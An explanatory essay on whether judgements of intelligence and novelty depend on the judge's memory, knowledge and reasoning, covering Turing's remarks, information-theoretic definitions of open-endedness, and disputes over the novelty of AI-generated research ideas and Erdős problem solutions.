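# Observer-relative measures of intelligence: whether capability judgements depend on the limits of the judge

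## What does it mean for a judgement of intelligence to depend on the judge?

A measure of intelligence is observer-relative when the score of a person, animal, program or AI model depends partly on who is judging. Every judge has limited memory, limited knowledge and a limited ability to follow arguments. So when someone calls a machine brilliant, or calls its proof new, the judgement depends on both the machine and the judge, and it can be hard to tell how much on each.

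In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing thought that whether we regard behaviour as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing we are judging. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2020) quotes this remark in *Rethinking Turing’s test and the philosophical implications*. It comes from "Intelligence as an emotional concept", the last section of "Intelligent Machinery", Turing's report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He thought we feel little temptation to see intelligence if we can explain and predict the behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. So two people can watch the same object and disagree about whether it is intelligent, because one of them has worked out its rules.

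Turing had tried this with chess. He used a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper in place of a computer. A rather poor player in another room received moves from either a second poor player or the paper machine, and might find it quite difficult to tell which. The person following the rules could see how they produced each move. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing made the same point about brains, saying that once we can see cause and effect at work in one, we stop calling it thinking and call it "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

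Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), wrote that "intelligence" seemed to him to mean little more than the performances we "respect, but do not understand". The roboticist Rodney Brooks later said likewise that intelligence is in the eye of the observer.

### Observers, artifacts and bits

Here, an observer is any person, group or machine that receives a system's outputs and predicts or interprets them. A judge is an observer who also gives a verdict, such as a score, a ranking or the label "new". An artifact is a single output, such as a proof, a chess move, a design or a text. A capability is what the system can do, not just what it did on one occasion.

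Much of this vocabulary comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, an observer looks at the artifacts so far and predicts a later one, and the loss measures how bad the prediction was. The paper defines novelty by a loss that keeps rising for an observer whose knowledge stays fixed. It leaves the choice of loss open. A convenient choice is to set the prediction loss to log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the observer gave to what actually happened.

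For a fair coin p is 1/2, and the loss is 1 bit. For a fair ten-sided die p is 1/10, and the loss is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. Losses add, so the total loss for two throws of the die is about 6.6 bits. An observer who was certain and right loses nothing, while one who gave a 1% chance to what happened loses about 6.6 bits on that one event.

The same event can be harder for one observer to predict than for another. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, imagine one person tossing a coin and another calling it. If the caller has only eyesight, the average loss is 1 bit per toss. The caller could also have sensors that measure how the coin leaves the hand, and a computer fast enough to work out how it will land. If the calls are then 99% reliable, and the caller knows it, the average loss drops to about 0.08 bits, even though the coin is the same.

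A large prediction loss is not a sign of intelligence. The loss on the die stays at 3.3 bits a throw forever, but nobody thinks the die is clever. This fits Turing's remark about behaviour with little plan behind it.

Suppose a mental calculator on stage is asked to multiply 97 by 103, and within a second she says "9,991". A child, an accountant and a mathematician in the audience each try to predict her answer, trusting that she will be right. The child knows only that the answer should have four digits, which leaves 9,000 numbers and a loss of about 13.1 bits. The accountant sees that the answer is within fifty or so of 10,000 and that it ends in 1, because 7 times 3 is 21. That leaves ten candidates and a loss of about 3.3 bits, the same as for a throw of the ten-sided die. The mathematician notices that 97 is 100 − 3 and 103 is 100 + 3, so the product must be 100² − 3², and has no loss.

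### Three claims that sound alike

"It depends on who is judging" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

One way a judgement can depend on the judge is that the definition of the property being judged includes an observer. Surprise is an example. The calculator's answer surprised the child but not the mathematician, and neither made a mistake. There is no further question of whether 9,991 was surprising in itself. Anyone who knows what the child knows can still calculate the 13.1 bits, so surprise is not a matter of taste.

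Philosophers call concepts that depend on the judge "response-dependent". Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, gives a general schema: something has the property F if and only if a specified kind of observer, in specified conditions, judges it to have F. This is part of what F means and needs no experiment to establish. The usual example is red, which on this view is whatever looks red to a normal viewer in normal light. The observer is hard to specify usefully, because defining the right observers as "those who get it right" makes the schema true but uninformative.

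Proudfoot thinks Turing understood intelligence in this way. In his best-known test, the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, on almost any subject, and tries to tell which is which. On Proudfoot's reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in that game. Appearing so is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might fail the test. The mathematician Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, goes further and holds that it makes no sense to speak of intelligence without reference to a given observer.

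A different claim is that the property belongs to the system, but the judge can establish only part of it. Whether the woman on the stage multiplies or recites products she has learned by heart is a fact about her, whoever is watching. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) bases its definition on this difference. A multiplication table for the numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries and grows with every number added, while a rule for multiplying stays the same size however many products it covers. Over any finite range, though, the table and the rule can give the same answers, so a judge cannot tell from correct answers alone which one produced them.

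A judge who knows something about a system's limits can still learn a lot about how it produces its answers. A table of all products of two six-digit numbers would need about 810 billion entries, more than anyone could memorise. If the accountant picks a few such pairs at random and confirms the performer's answers on a pocket calculator, it is no longer believable that she is reciting them from memory. The child cannot run this test, but the performer's method, whatever it is, is the same whether or not the accountant is there.

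Choi takes the same position on a more abstract question, whether one output of a system can be predicted from another. The true answer depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Choi writes that there is a fact of the matter "even if no finite interrogator reaches it", and that two interrogators disagree only because one comes closer to it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) warns that if a system performs far above the evaluator's own capability, the evaluator's tests can no longer reliably verify that performance.

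One theory can make claims about both definition and evidence. Murty and colleagues describe a capability as a fixed pattern of acceptable answers to questions, without reference to an evaluator. They also say that a claim of intelligence means something only relative to a stated class of evaluators. This sounds like the view about "surprising", but what varies with the evaluator is how well it can tell the model's answers from the fixed pattern.

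Judges can also differ in their standards. Suppose that after the show the calculator explains the shortcut for 97 times 103, the methods for longer numbers, and her years of practice. All three spectators now know the same facts. The child still says she is a genius, because she was quick and right. The accountant wants to see ten thousand products without a mistake before calling her one, and the mathematician would reserve the word for whoever discovered the methods. No further test of the calculator could settle their disagreement, because they have different standards for what makes someone a genius.

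Minsky's definition mixes two of these ideas. What we do not understand depends on what we know, whereas what we respect depends on a standard. He also noticed that learning can change the standard, since a mathematical proof comes to seem trivial once we really understand it. Motives can change it too, for example by making judges stricter about what counts as human. Wheeler describes versions of Turing's test in which judges meet the contestants one at a time and regularly mistake humans for machines, presumably because they are so anxious not to be fooled by a computer.

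We can tell the three claims apart by asking what would end the disagreement. If judges disagree about whether something is surprising, they only need to say whom it surprises. If they disagree about whether the calculator multiplies or recites, a better test would help. If they have different standards, they have to agree on one or accept that they are answering different questions.

Turing's 1948 remark does not settle which of these he meant, since it concerns what we regard as intelligent, and one can think that we are often wrong about that. The philosopher James Moor treats the imitation game as a source of evidence, so that if a machine passes a rigorous version, we have good inductive grounds to credit it with thinking. Proudfoot replies that Turing had no interest in the machine's inner workings. In the 1952 discussion the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the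 test, one may not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and Proudfoot reports that Turing agreed. Wheeler says only that Turing did not object, which is weaker support. Proudfoot has a better argument from the game's design. The game measures how often the interrogator goes wrong, whereas someone who wanted only to learn about the machine could have set it a series of problems. So Turing probably had something like a response-dependent concept in mind. He may still have been wrong about intelligence, which other writers have tried to define without an observer.

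### How a judge's limits bend the verdict

Memory, reasoning power and breadth of knowledge are the three limits that matter most. Hughes and colleagues discuss all of them, and treat the observer's abilities as large or small relative to the breadth of the subject. Saying that a judge overrates or underrates a system assumes that the system has a capability the judge can get wrong. The child can overrate the calculator, but not how surprising 9,991 was to the child. Each limit can make a judge overrate or underrate a system, so always raising or always lowering a weak judge's scores won't correct them.

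A spectator's poor memory can make the calculator seem more or less capable than she is. Suppose she knows only fifty products by heart, and friends in the audience call them out every week. A spectator who forgets last week's show will take all fifty answers as new and assume she could give endlessly many more. Now suppose she silently adds up all her answers during the evening and announces the total at the end. A spectator who has forgotten the earlier answers will hear only another number and miss the most impressive thing she did that night.

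A judge with weak reasoning overrates a performance when they cannot work out an easy way to get the result. The child imagines a long multiplication done incredibly fast, while the mathematician sees 10,000 minus 9. Similarly, Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory that wandered around offices collecting soda cans, seemed to plan its paths and build maps. It did neither, and it kept no information for longer than three seconds.

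How weak reasoning leads a judge to underrate someone is less obvious, but Frosini explains it well. We call someone contradictory when they act differently in what looks to us like the same situation. If the situations differ in a way we can't detect, sensible adaptation looks like inconsistency. Suppose the calculator answers "9,991" to one person and "about ten thousand" to another, because she gathers that the second only wants a rough idea of what an order will cost. A judge who misses the difference between the two requests will mark her down for giving two answers to one question. Frosini proves a version of this for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed local rules. According to the theorem, any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory for its observer. Intelligence there means roughly the ability to survive changes in the environment, and the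 theorem depends on assumptions that Frosini admits some readers may reject. It therefore shows how the mistake can arise, but not how often people make it.

Even judges who reason well and forget nothing can misjudge ability if their knowledge is narrow. The accountant may follow every step of the difference-of-squares shortcut but, never having seen it before, credit the calculator with inventing something that is in school algebra books. The accountant may also underrate her. If someone calls out "9,991" and she replies "97 times 103", the accountant may think she has used the same trick in reverse. The mathematician knows that, with the methods people use in their heads, finding a number's factors is usually much harder than multiplying them, and so wonders how she did it.

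## How can novelty be defined relative to an observer?

The mental calculator surprised the child with one answer. It is harder to say what it would take for a performer, or a program, to keep producing new things year after year. Researchers who simulate evolution have argued about this for decades under the name "open-endedness". Real evolution keeps producing new kinds of creature, while most simulations have ended up settling down or repeating themselves. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer. They build on researcher Lisa Soros's remark that an open-ended system surprises us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". One condition in their definition requires that the system surprise the observer, and another requires that the surprises make sense afterwards.

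### The two conditions

An observer who has seen a system's artifacts up to time t uses them to build a statistical model, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly that model predicts artifact number T. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training AI agents to work with unfamiliar partners, distinguishes t, which marks how much the observer has seen, from T, which marks the artifact they must predict. For example, ℓ(3, 10) is the loss on the tenth artifact for an observer who has seen only the first three.

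The novelty condition is:

For every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

E is the expected value, the average over any randomness in the system, which one could estimate by running many identical copies of the system. The formula means that if the observer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, every future artifact will be followed by a later one that the frozen observer predicts even worse on average. Each artifact doesn't have to be harder to predict than the last, so a laboratory can publish a run of routine papers as long as a less predictable one eventually follows. The loss doesn't have to grow without limit either, since it could approach a ceiling in ever smaller steps.

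The learnability condition is:

For every T, and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is open-ended to an observer if and only if its artifacts are both novel and learnable to that observer. Learnability requires that an observer who has seen more of the earlier artifacts predicts any given later one better. This condition is strict, because every extra artifact has to help. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which seeing more artifacts only has to be unlikely to make a prediction worse.

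Their informal example is a research student who follows the papers of a laboratory elsewhere. If the student knows only Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict, quantum mechanics is harder, and present-day particle physics is far beyond what the student could predict. But reading the earlier papers makes each later one easier to predict, which is partly why scientists cite them.

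A toy case shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a machine's first artifact is one random digit, and each later artifact is the previous one with a new random digit added to the end. An observer who has seen t artifacts knows the first t digits of artifact T and has to guess the other T − t, each of which adds about 3.3 bits to the expected loss. After three artifacts, the expected loss is 6.6 bits on the fifth and 23.3 bits on the tenth. After nine, it is only 3.3 bits on the tenth. The loss is higher for artifacts further ahead and falls as the observer sees more, so the machine is open-ended, although it is not inventive in the ordinary sense.

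Hughes and colleagues also state the definition in terms of compression, and conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. In this version, the observer encodes an artifact as a string of 0s and 1s instead of predicting it, using what they have already seen to keep the string short. Novelty means that there is always a later artifact that needs a longer string, and learnability means that a longer history shortens the string. The observer may leave out details as long as the error stays below a set limit. The two versions are closely connected when we measure loss in bits, because an ideal code uses about log₂(1/p) binary digits for an event of probability p. For example, someone who has seen nine of the machine's printouts can record the tenth as "the same again, then a 7", where only the 7 adds to the string's length.

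### What the observer tries to predict

The observer chooses the loss, and so decides which features of an artifact matter. The research student probably doesn't care which font a paper uses, and if the loss doesn't depend on fonts, a new font won't count as novel. Hughes and colleagues treat a feature as interesting if the observer has decided it is useful to learn about, and they have no separate measure of how interesting an artifact is.

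The definition also requires the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowing anything about the system, and to use a loss that treats artifacts and predictions equally. Otherwise an observer could discard the artifacts, make up a sequence that is both novel and learnable, and credit it to the system. This would be like leaving a stack of papers unread, doing one's own research, and then praising the papers as open-ended.

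The rule prevents this kind of cheating, but it can also miss unexpected kinds of novelty. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, objects that most definitions make researchers specify in advance what they will measure, whereas open-ended systems produce kinds of novelty that nobody can fully anticipate. Suppose the student decides to predict only the laboratory's results. If the laboratory then starts inventing new instruments, its work will look no more novel than before. The student could choose a loss that includes every feature of a paper, but then a change of font would also count as novel.

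### Televisions and aircraft

Random noise is an obvious test for any definition of novelty, because it is always unpredictable but soon becomes boring. Hughes and colleagues consider a television that shows uniform static. Once an observer learns that all patterns are equally likely, there is nothing more to learn. The loss stays high, as it does for a fair die, but it doesn't rise, so the television is not novel. The formula gives the same result even before the observer has learned this, because every future frame of the same static is, on average, equally hard for any frozen model to predict.

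If someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may bring something novel. But learnability fails, because even a long history of old channels doesn't help an observer predict the next one. Like the first television, this one is not open-ended for any observer.

For other systems the answer depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. The designs may be novel to a mouse, but it can't grasp the principles behind them however many it sees. They surprise a student of aerospace engineering, who learns from them. A superintelligent alien who already knows all about aerospace could analyse any of the designs but finds nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only to the student but, as with surprise, neither the mouse nor the alien is mistaken. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition in *Position*,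 but note that it "introduces subjectivity". Hughes and colleagues had already argued that the definition becomes objective once we name the observer.

### Time, memory, breadth and skill

An observer can watch only for a limited time, which Hughes and colleagues call a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). In one kind of task, the agent has to find out which objects combine usefully. Most tasks drawn at random are too hard or too easy to learn from, so an automatic curriculum picks tasks at the edge of what the agent can do. After training, AdA could adapt to unseen tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

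The artifacts here are versions of the agent saved during training, and the observer tries to predict what each version will be able to do. Hughes and colleagues report that novelty begins to plateau after about a month of training. Someone who watches for three weeks could therefore call AdA open-ended, while someone who watches for a year would not. The plateau comes from the limited variety of the tasks, though they are numerous, and from the size of the agent's neural network, so the observer's time horizon affects only whether they see it.

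An observer's memory also affects whether it finds something open-ended. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty will occasionally find one less predictable than any before it, and because subjects are connected, earlier articles help with later ones. Eventually the reader's memory fills up and they forget older articles. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder. From then on, a longer history doesn't reliably help, so learnability fails even though many Wikipedia articles would still surprise the reader. A machine with a larger memory might still find the same articles open-ended. Hughes and colleagues add that human technology stays open-ended to us only because we can compress what we know into a form that our collective memory can hold.

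If the same person reads only about elliptic curve cryptography, which encrypts messages using the arithmetic of certain curves, they have far fewer articles to read and can understand them all. Novelty then fails because nothing is left to discover. But this limit comes from the fixed set of articles rather than the subject. As Hughes and colleagues point out, people often make new discoveries in narrow fields by experimenting and reasoning.

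The game of Go shows how much the observer's skill matters. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated a human world champion in 2016, trained by playing against itself, as did its successor AlphaZero. Hughes and colleagues treat the strategies that such a program plays at successive stages of training as its artifacts. An oracle who knows perfect play, and predicts how each version will score against it, finds none of them novel. An expert finds them novel and can learn from them. AlphaZero becomes novel to an average player earlier in training, but its style eventually becomes so unusual that the player can't work out how to improve by studying it. It is then no longer learnable for the average player, although the expert is still learning from it.

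Hughes and colleagues say that people can raise their win rate against AlphaGo by studying its play, and they cite *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). That study measured the quality of professionals' moves rather than their win rate against AlphaGo. It used another superhuman program, KataGo, to rate 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In the older games, the first move that departed from every recorded game was on average about 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves, but after the programs arrived the gap was about 0.09 points.

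Shin and colleagues found evidence that the professionals had not simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's top-rated move, and these moves improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had recorded before. An earlier study of Go players, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), reports that seeing an AI's reasoning processes seems to improve human decisions. A system's learnability may therefore depend on how much of its reasoning the observer can see. These findings are good evidence that experts learned something, but only indirect evidence for the formal condition, because nobody asked the players to predict what the next version of AlphaGo would do.

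A program can also be open-ended to experts and still leave large parts of the game unexplored. Hughes and colleagues mention strategies that were found by computer search, beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### A string that repeats for ever

An observer with limited memory may never learn to predict a system, even when there is very little to know about it. Suppose a machine holds a fixed string of 1,000 random digits and prints it endlessly. Two observers know how the machine works but haven't seen the string. Anna can look back over the last 1,000 digits. Her prediction loss is 3.3 bits per digit on the first pass, or about 3,322 bits in all. After that, she predicts whatever appeared 1,000 digits earlier, with no further loss.

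Ben can look back over only the last 100 digits and keeps no other record. Those digits don't help him predict the next one, because the string's maker drew every digit independently. He loses about 3.3 bits per digit from the first pass to the millionth, so he cannot tell the machine from a ten-sided die.

Crutchfield and Feldman prove a more general result in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (2001): a source looks more random than it is to anyone who ignores connections between symbols more than a certain number of steps apart. With ten possible symbols, an observer who guesses sensibly loses at most log₂ 10 bits a symbol on average, and Ben loses that much. The observer in their paper, unlike Ben, records how often each short block of symbols occurs. Someone who did this could predict the next digit of the string from the previous ten, because a run of ten digits is very unlikely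 to occur twice in a string of 1,000. They would need a table of the digit that follows each run, which takes much more memory than Ben has.

The machine's output stays unpredictable to Ben, with his loss constant at 3.3 bits. This is weaker than novelty in the formal sense, which requires that something even harder to predict always lies ahead. The output is also not learnable for him, since he never improves, so the machine is not open-ended to him. It is not open-ended to Anna either, because after one pass she knows everything it will print.

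### Rival definitions

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler observer-based definition a year before Hughes and colleagues. A process is open-ended to an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer regards as new. The observer, which can be a person or an algorithm, decides how different something must be to count as new. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things, because another new one always follows.

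Sigaud and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3. A naive observer accepts each goal as new, while a demanding one wants something "substantially new". These observers may know exactly the same things and differ only in their standards. Under the later definition by Hughes and colleagues, the counting goals fail for any observer who has spotted the pattern, because that observer can predict the next goal perfectly. The definitions differ over whether "new" means unlike anything before or hard to predict. Hughes and colleagues also require learnability, which excludes television static even though it can keep showing patterns that nobody has seen, and they count this as an advantage. Sigaud and colleagues have no such condition and would have to rely on a demanding observer to exclude static.

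Both definitions are hard to test because nobody can watch a system forever. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the total number of new goals an agent has discovered over time. If the total levels off, the agent is not open-ended, but if it keeps rising, even slowly, one can extrapolate that the discoveries would continue. AdA shows how risky this extrapolation is, because no plateau was visible during the first weeks of training.

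Novelty and learnability together don't show that a system is getting better at anything, as the digit-printing machine illustrates. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make this objection to both papers in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, and propose measuring useful information instead. In their setup, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, like a gambler choosing between slot machines without knowing which ones pay best. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward is the least information about the environment that would let an agent earn that much on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its rewards at a steady rate.

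Suppose a gambler faces eight slot machines. Three bits are enough to identify any one of them, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed three, even if a single pull reveals a machine's payout to infinitely many decimal places. The gambler can therefore gain unlimited information that doesn't help them win. By contrast, Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward. The amount is usually negative, but about one switch in six is worth turning on. There are always more good switches to find, and the agent has to learn about them to keep increasing its reward.

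This definition doesn't require an outside observer to be surprised, but someone must choose the reward. It also still measures information from a particular starting point, since Zhu and Van Roy use probabilities to represent what the agent's designer doesn't know beforehand. It differs from what Soros had in mind because a system could keep earning more reward in ways that no human could learn from.

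### Systems that run ahead of their observers

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues argued that the foundation models of the time were not open-ended. Their argument resembles the one about television static. Foundation models, such as large language models, are trained on a very large but fixed set of data. Since a model was able to learn the patterns in its data, a sufficiently capable observer can learn them too, and the model can't be endlessly novel to that observer. It might seem endlessly novel to people on a broad enough subject, because they start to forget before they have seen everything it can produce. On narrower tasks such as planning, Hughes and colleagues wrote, the models' limits in producing novel, correct solutions became clear.

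That last judgement is out of date, because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics with solutions that were new to everyone. Sheth and colleagues describe how recent systems use foundation models as components that explore, use tools and improve their own work over long periods, with scientific discovery among the applications. Hughes and colleagues had recommended something close to this. They also admitted that their argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, or when its context lets it combine ideas and check the results against something outside itself. Even an observer who knows all the patterns in the training data may not have the computing time to work out where a long chain of reasoning will lead.

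The discoveries do not prove that these systems are open-ended. However many there have been so far, the novelty condition requires a still less predictable one later, and Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed. But the discoveries make it more pressing to ask what happens if a system keeps advancing and people can't keep up. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a system stops being open-ended to humans, because they can no longer learn from it. Their definition therefore classifies it the same way as a system that has stopped producing anything new. To tell these cases apart, one has to check which condition failed. Novelty fails for AdA after a month, and learnability fails for the mouse looking at aircraft.

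Hughes and colleagues think that people can't properly oversee a system whose artifacts they can't understand. They want designers to build systems that help human observers understand the systems' output, for example by explaining results or aiming to teach people. Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author, has since co-founded Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* (2026), he draws on the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for humans to keep up with or understand.

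## When does a judge's memory decide what counts as new?

When reviewers call a paper new, they usually mean that nobody has done the work before. This differs from the formal novelty condition, which concerns how hard later artifacts are to predict. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if thousands of people had it earlier. She calls it historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody else has had it before. A schoolgirl who works out on her own that 97 × 103 is 100² − 3² has had a P-creative idea but not an H-creative one, because mathematicians have known the trick since antiquity.

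Both terms describe the person who has the idea. The girl's teacher may think her trick is a discovery, but that doesn't change whether she worked it out herself or who did so before her. Historical novelty therefore doesn't depend on the judge, although a judge can establish only part of it. One old paper is enough to show that an idea isn't historically new, but a search that finds nothing may have missed an earlier paper.

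P-creativity is harder to apply to a language model. An idea that looks like the model's own may be somewhere in its training data, and judges usually can't check, so they compare the idea with what they remember and what they can find. Since 2024, judges of AI output have several times withdrawn or qualified claims that something was new after someone remembered more or searched harder.

### Rating research ideas, and looking for their sources

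In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from experts. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, of whom 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed both sets without knowing which ideas came from the model. The team matched the ideas by topic and edited them into a similar style so that reviewers couldn't easily guess the source from the prose. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The reviewers thought the AI ideas slightly less feasible.

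Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for similarities between 50 AI-written research documents and existing work, whereas the reviewers had been asked to score the ideas. The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased earlier work, with a method that matched it part for part, or borrowed significantly from it. The overlap wasn't obvious from the documents, which didn't acknowledge their sources and got past automated plagiarism detectors.

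Copying on that scale could explain the AI's whole lead in the 2024 study. Suppose 24% of the AI ideas had a hidden source, and a reviewer who knew the source would have given them 2 out of 10 instead of the average 5.64. The AI average would then fall by 0.24 × 3.64, or about 0.87 points, to 4.77, just below the human average.

That calculation only shows what is possible. Gupta and Pruthi did not search the same set of ideas, and the human ideas in the 2024 study may have had forgotten precedents too. Their 24% covers only AI documents, so it can't show that AI copies more than people do. It is also imprecise, because with 50 documents, sampling error alone gives a range of about 14% to 37%. Experts who know they are looking for copying will probably find more of it, especially since "borrowed significantly" leaves room for different standards. Even so, their study shows that novelty scores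 from reviewers who aren't searching for sources can be badly wrong.

Reviewers also saw each idea without the rest of the model's output. For each topic, Si and colleagues had the model generate about 4,000 rough ideas, and only around 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Someone who had read all 4,000 might have found the model much less inventive, even without knowing any earlier papers.

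*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas had been carried out. Human and AI ideas were randomly assigned to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers rated the papers blind and had a week for each review. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, on novelty as well as on excitement and effectiveness, and the AI ideas lost their lead.

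The second group of reviewers judged finished papers with experiments, while the first group had seen only proposals. A disappointing result can make the idea behind it seem less original, so the second group's scores don't show that they had recognised the AI ideas as old. Under the review form's instructions, they had to treat everything published before December 2024 as existing work, and the lowest novelty score was for an idea "essentially identical to many existing papers". The form therefore defined novelty relative to the whole literature up to that date, although no reviewer knows all of it.

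### What "open" meant for the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports a total of 1,217 problems, of which 652 were then unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom's aim was partly to see whether modern techniques could solve the more obscure problems. The hard problems that remained could then "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge".

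That depends on knowing which problems are unsolved. Bloom marked a problem "open" if he hadn't seen a paper that solved it. In practice, the label meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. People were correcting these labels long before they caused embarrassment. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved", and in some cases someone had only rediscovered or verified a solution that was years old.

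In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney tried using ChatGPT to check the literature, and it pointed him to a paper that solved one of the open Erdős problems. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. As eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports, he replied that GPT-5 had found references "that I personally was unaware of", and Weil deleted the post.

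Bloom, who maintained the list, didn't know of the solutions, but they had already been published. GPT-5 was useful in finding papers he had missed, but Weil had announced that it had solved the problems itself. Because his mistake was about whether the solutions were new, it wasn't evidence for or against an AI system's ability to solve such problems. People who cited it as proof that the models could only look things up drew the wrong conclusion.

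In the following months, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", according to a page the mathematician Terence Tao started to track them. Most of the help was still literature search, but in many cases models combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician.

Mathematicians also became more careful about comparing AI proofs with earlier work. When Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, in number theory, Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open mathematical problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, but that Tao found its proof "rather different" from them. In this case a well-informed judge was more willing to call the work new, since a judge must know the older arguments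 to tell that a similar-looking one is different.

Another way to find a proof's sources is to read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. *About that Erdős problem*, siliconreckoner's commentary on a different Erdős problem, names papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna that OpenAI's model probably used, judging by its chain of thought. This evidence is often better than a literature search, which can show that two arguments are alike but not that one came from the other. Judges can use it only if the developer lets them see the chain of thought.

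At the time of Somani's proof, the success rate in a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems was only one or two per cent, but that figure is now out of date. For a benchmark, Bloom picked the 68 open problems that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 at once, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* records. These results are unlikely to have come from lost papers, because mathematicians had by then spent a year using AI to search for such papers.

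### New theorems from older ideas

A theorem can be historically new even though the main ideas in its proof are not. In early August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model and said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts then spent several days with the nearly 250-page paper and found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement.

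One of the two results improves the best estimate of how tightly one can pack balls in a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as original, but Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, had published it with a collaborator in 2016. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a note on Yeshiva University's website, reports that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper as its first hit. An hour later, OpenAI's own posting ranked above it. The test is a little unfair, because someone who knows the paper knows which words to type. But it shows how quickly search results can become misleading about who was first.

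One explanation the note considers is that OpenAI was careless. The other is that its model has absorbed the literature so thoroughly that the company can no longer find where an argument came from. The second would be more worrying for anyone judging novelty, because even the people who built the model would have to search for its sources like everyone else.

The other result settles a long-standing question about groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The question was whether every group is "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can approximate it faithfully in a particular way, and OpenAI's paper establishes that at least one is not. The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at the University of Cambridge, until he examined it as he would a human's work. He and some colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and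 2019. In his view, those papers show that people were not stuck on the problem. He says OpenAI's mathematicians did their best in the paper to credit the ideas, and he blames the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

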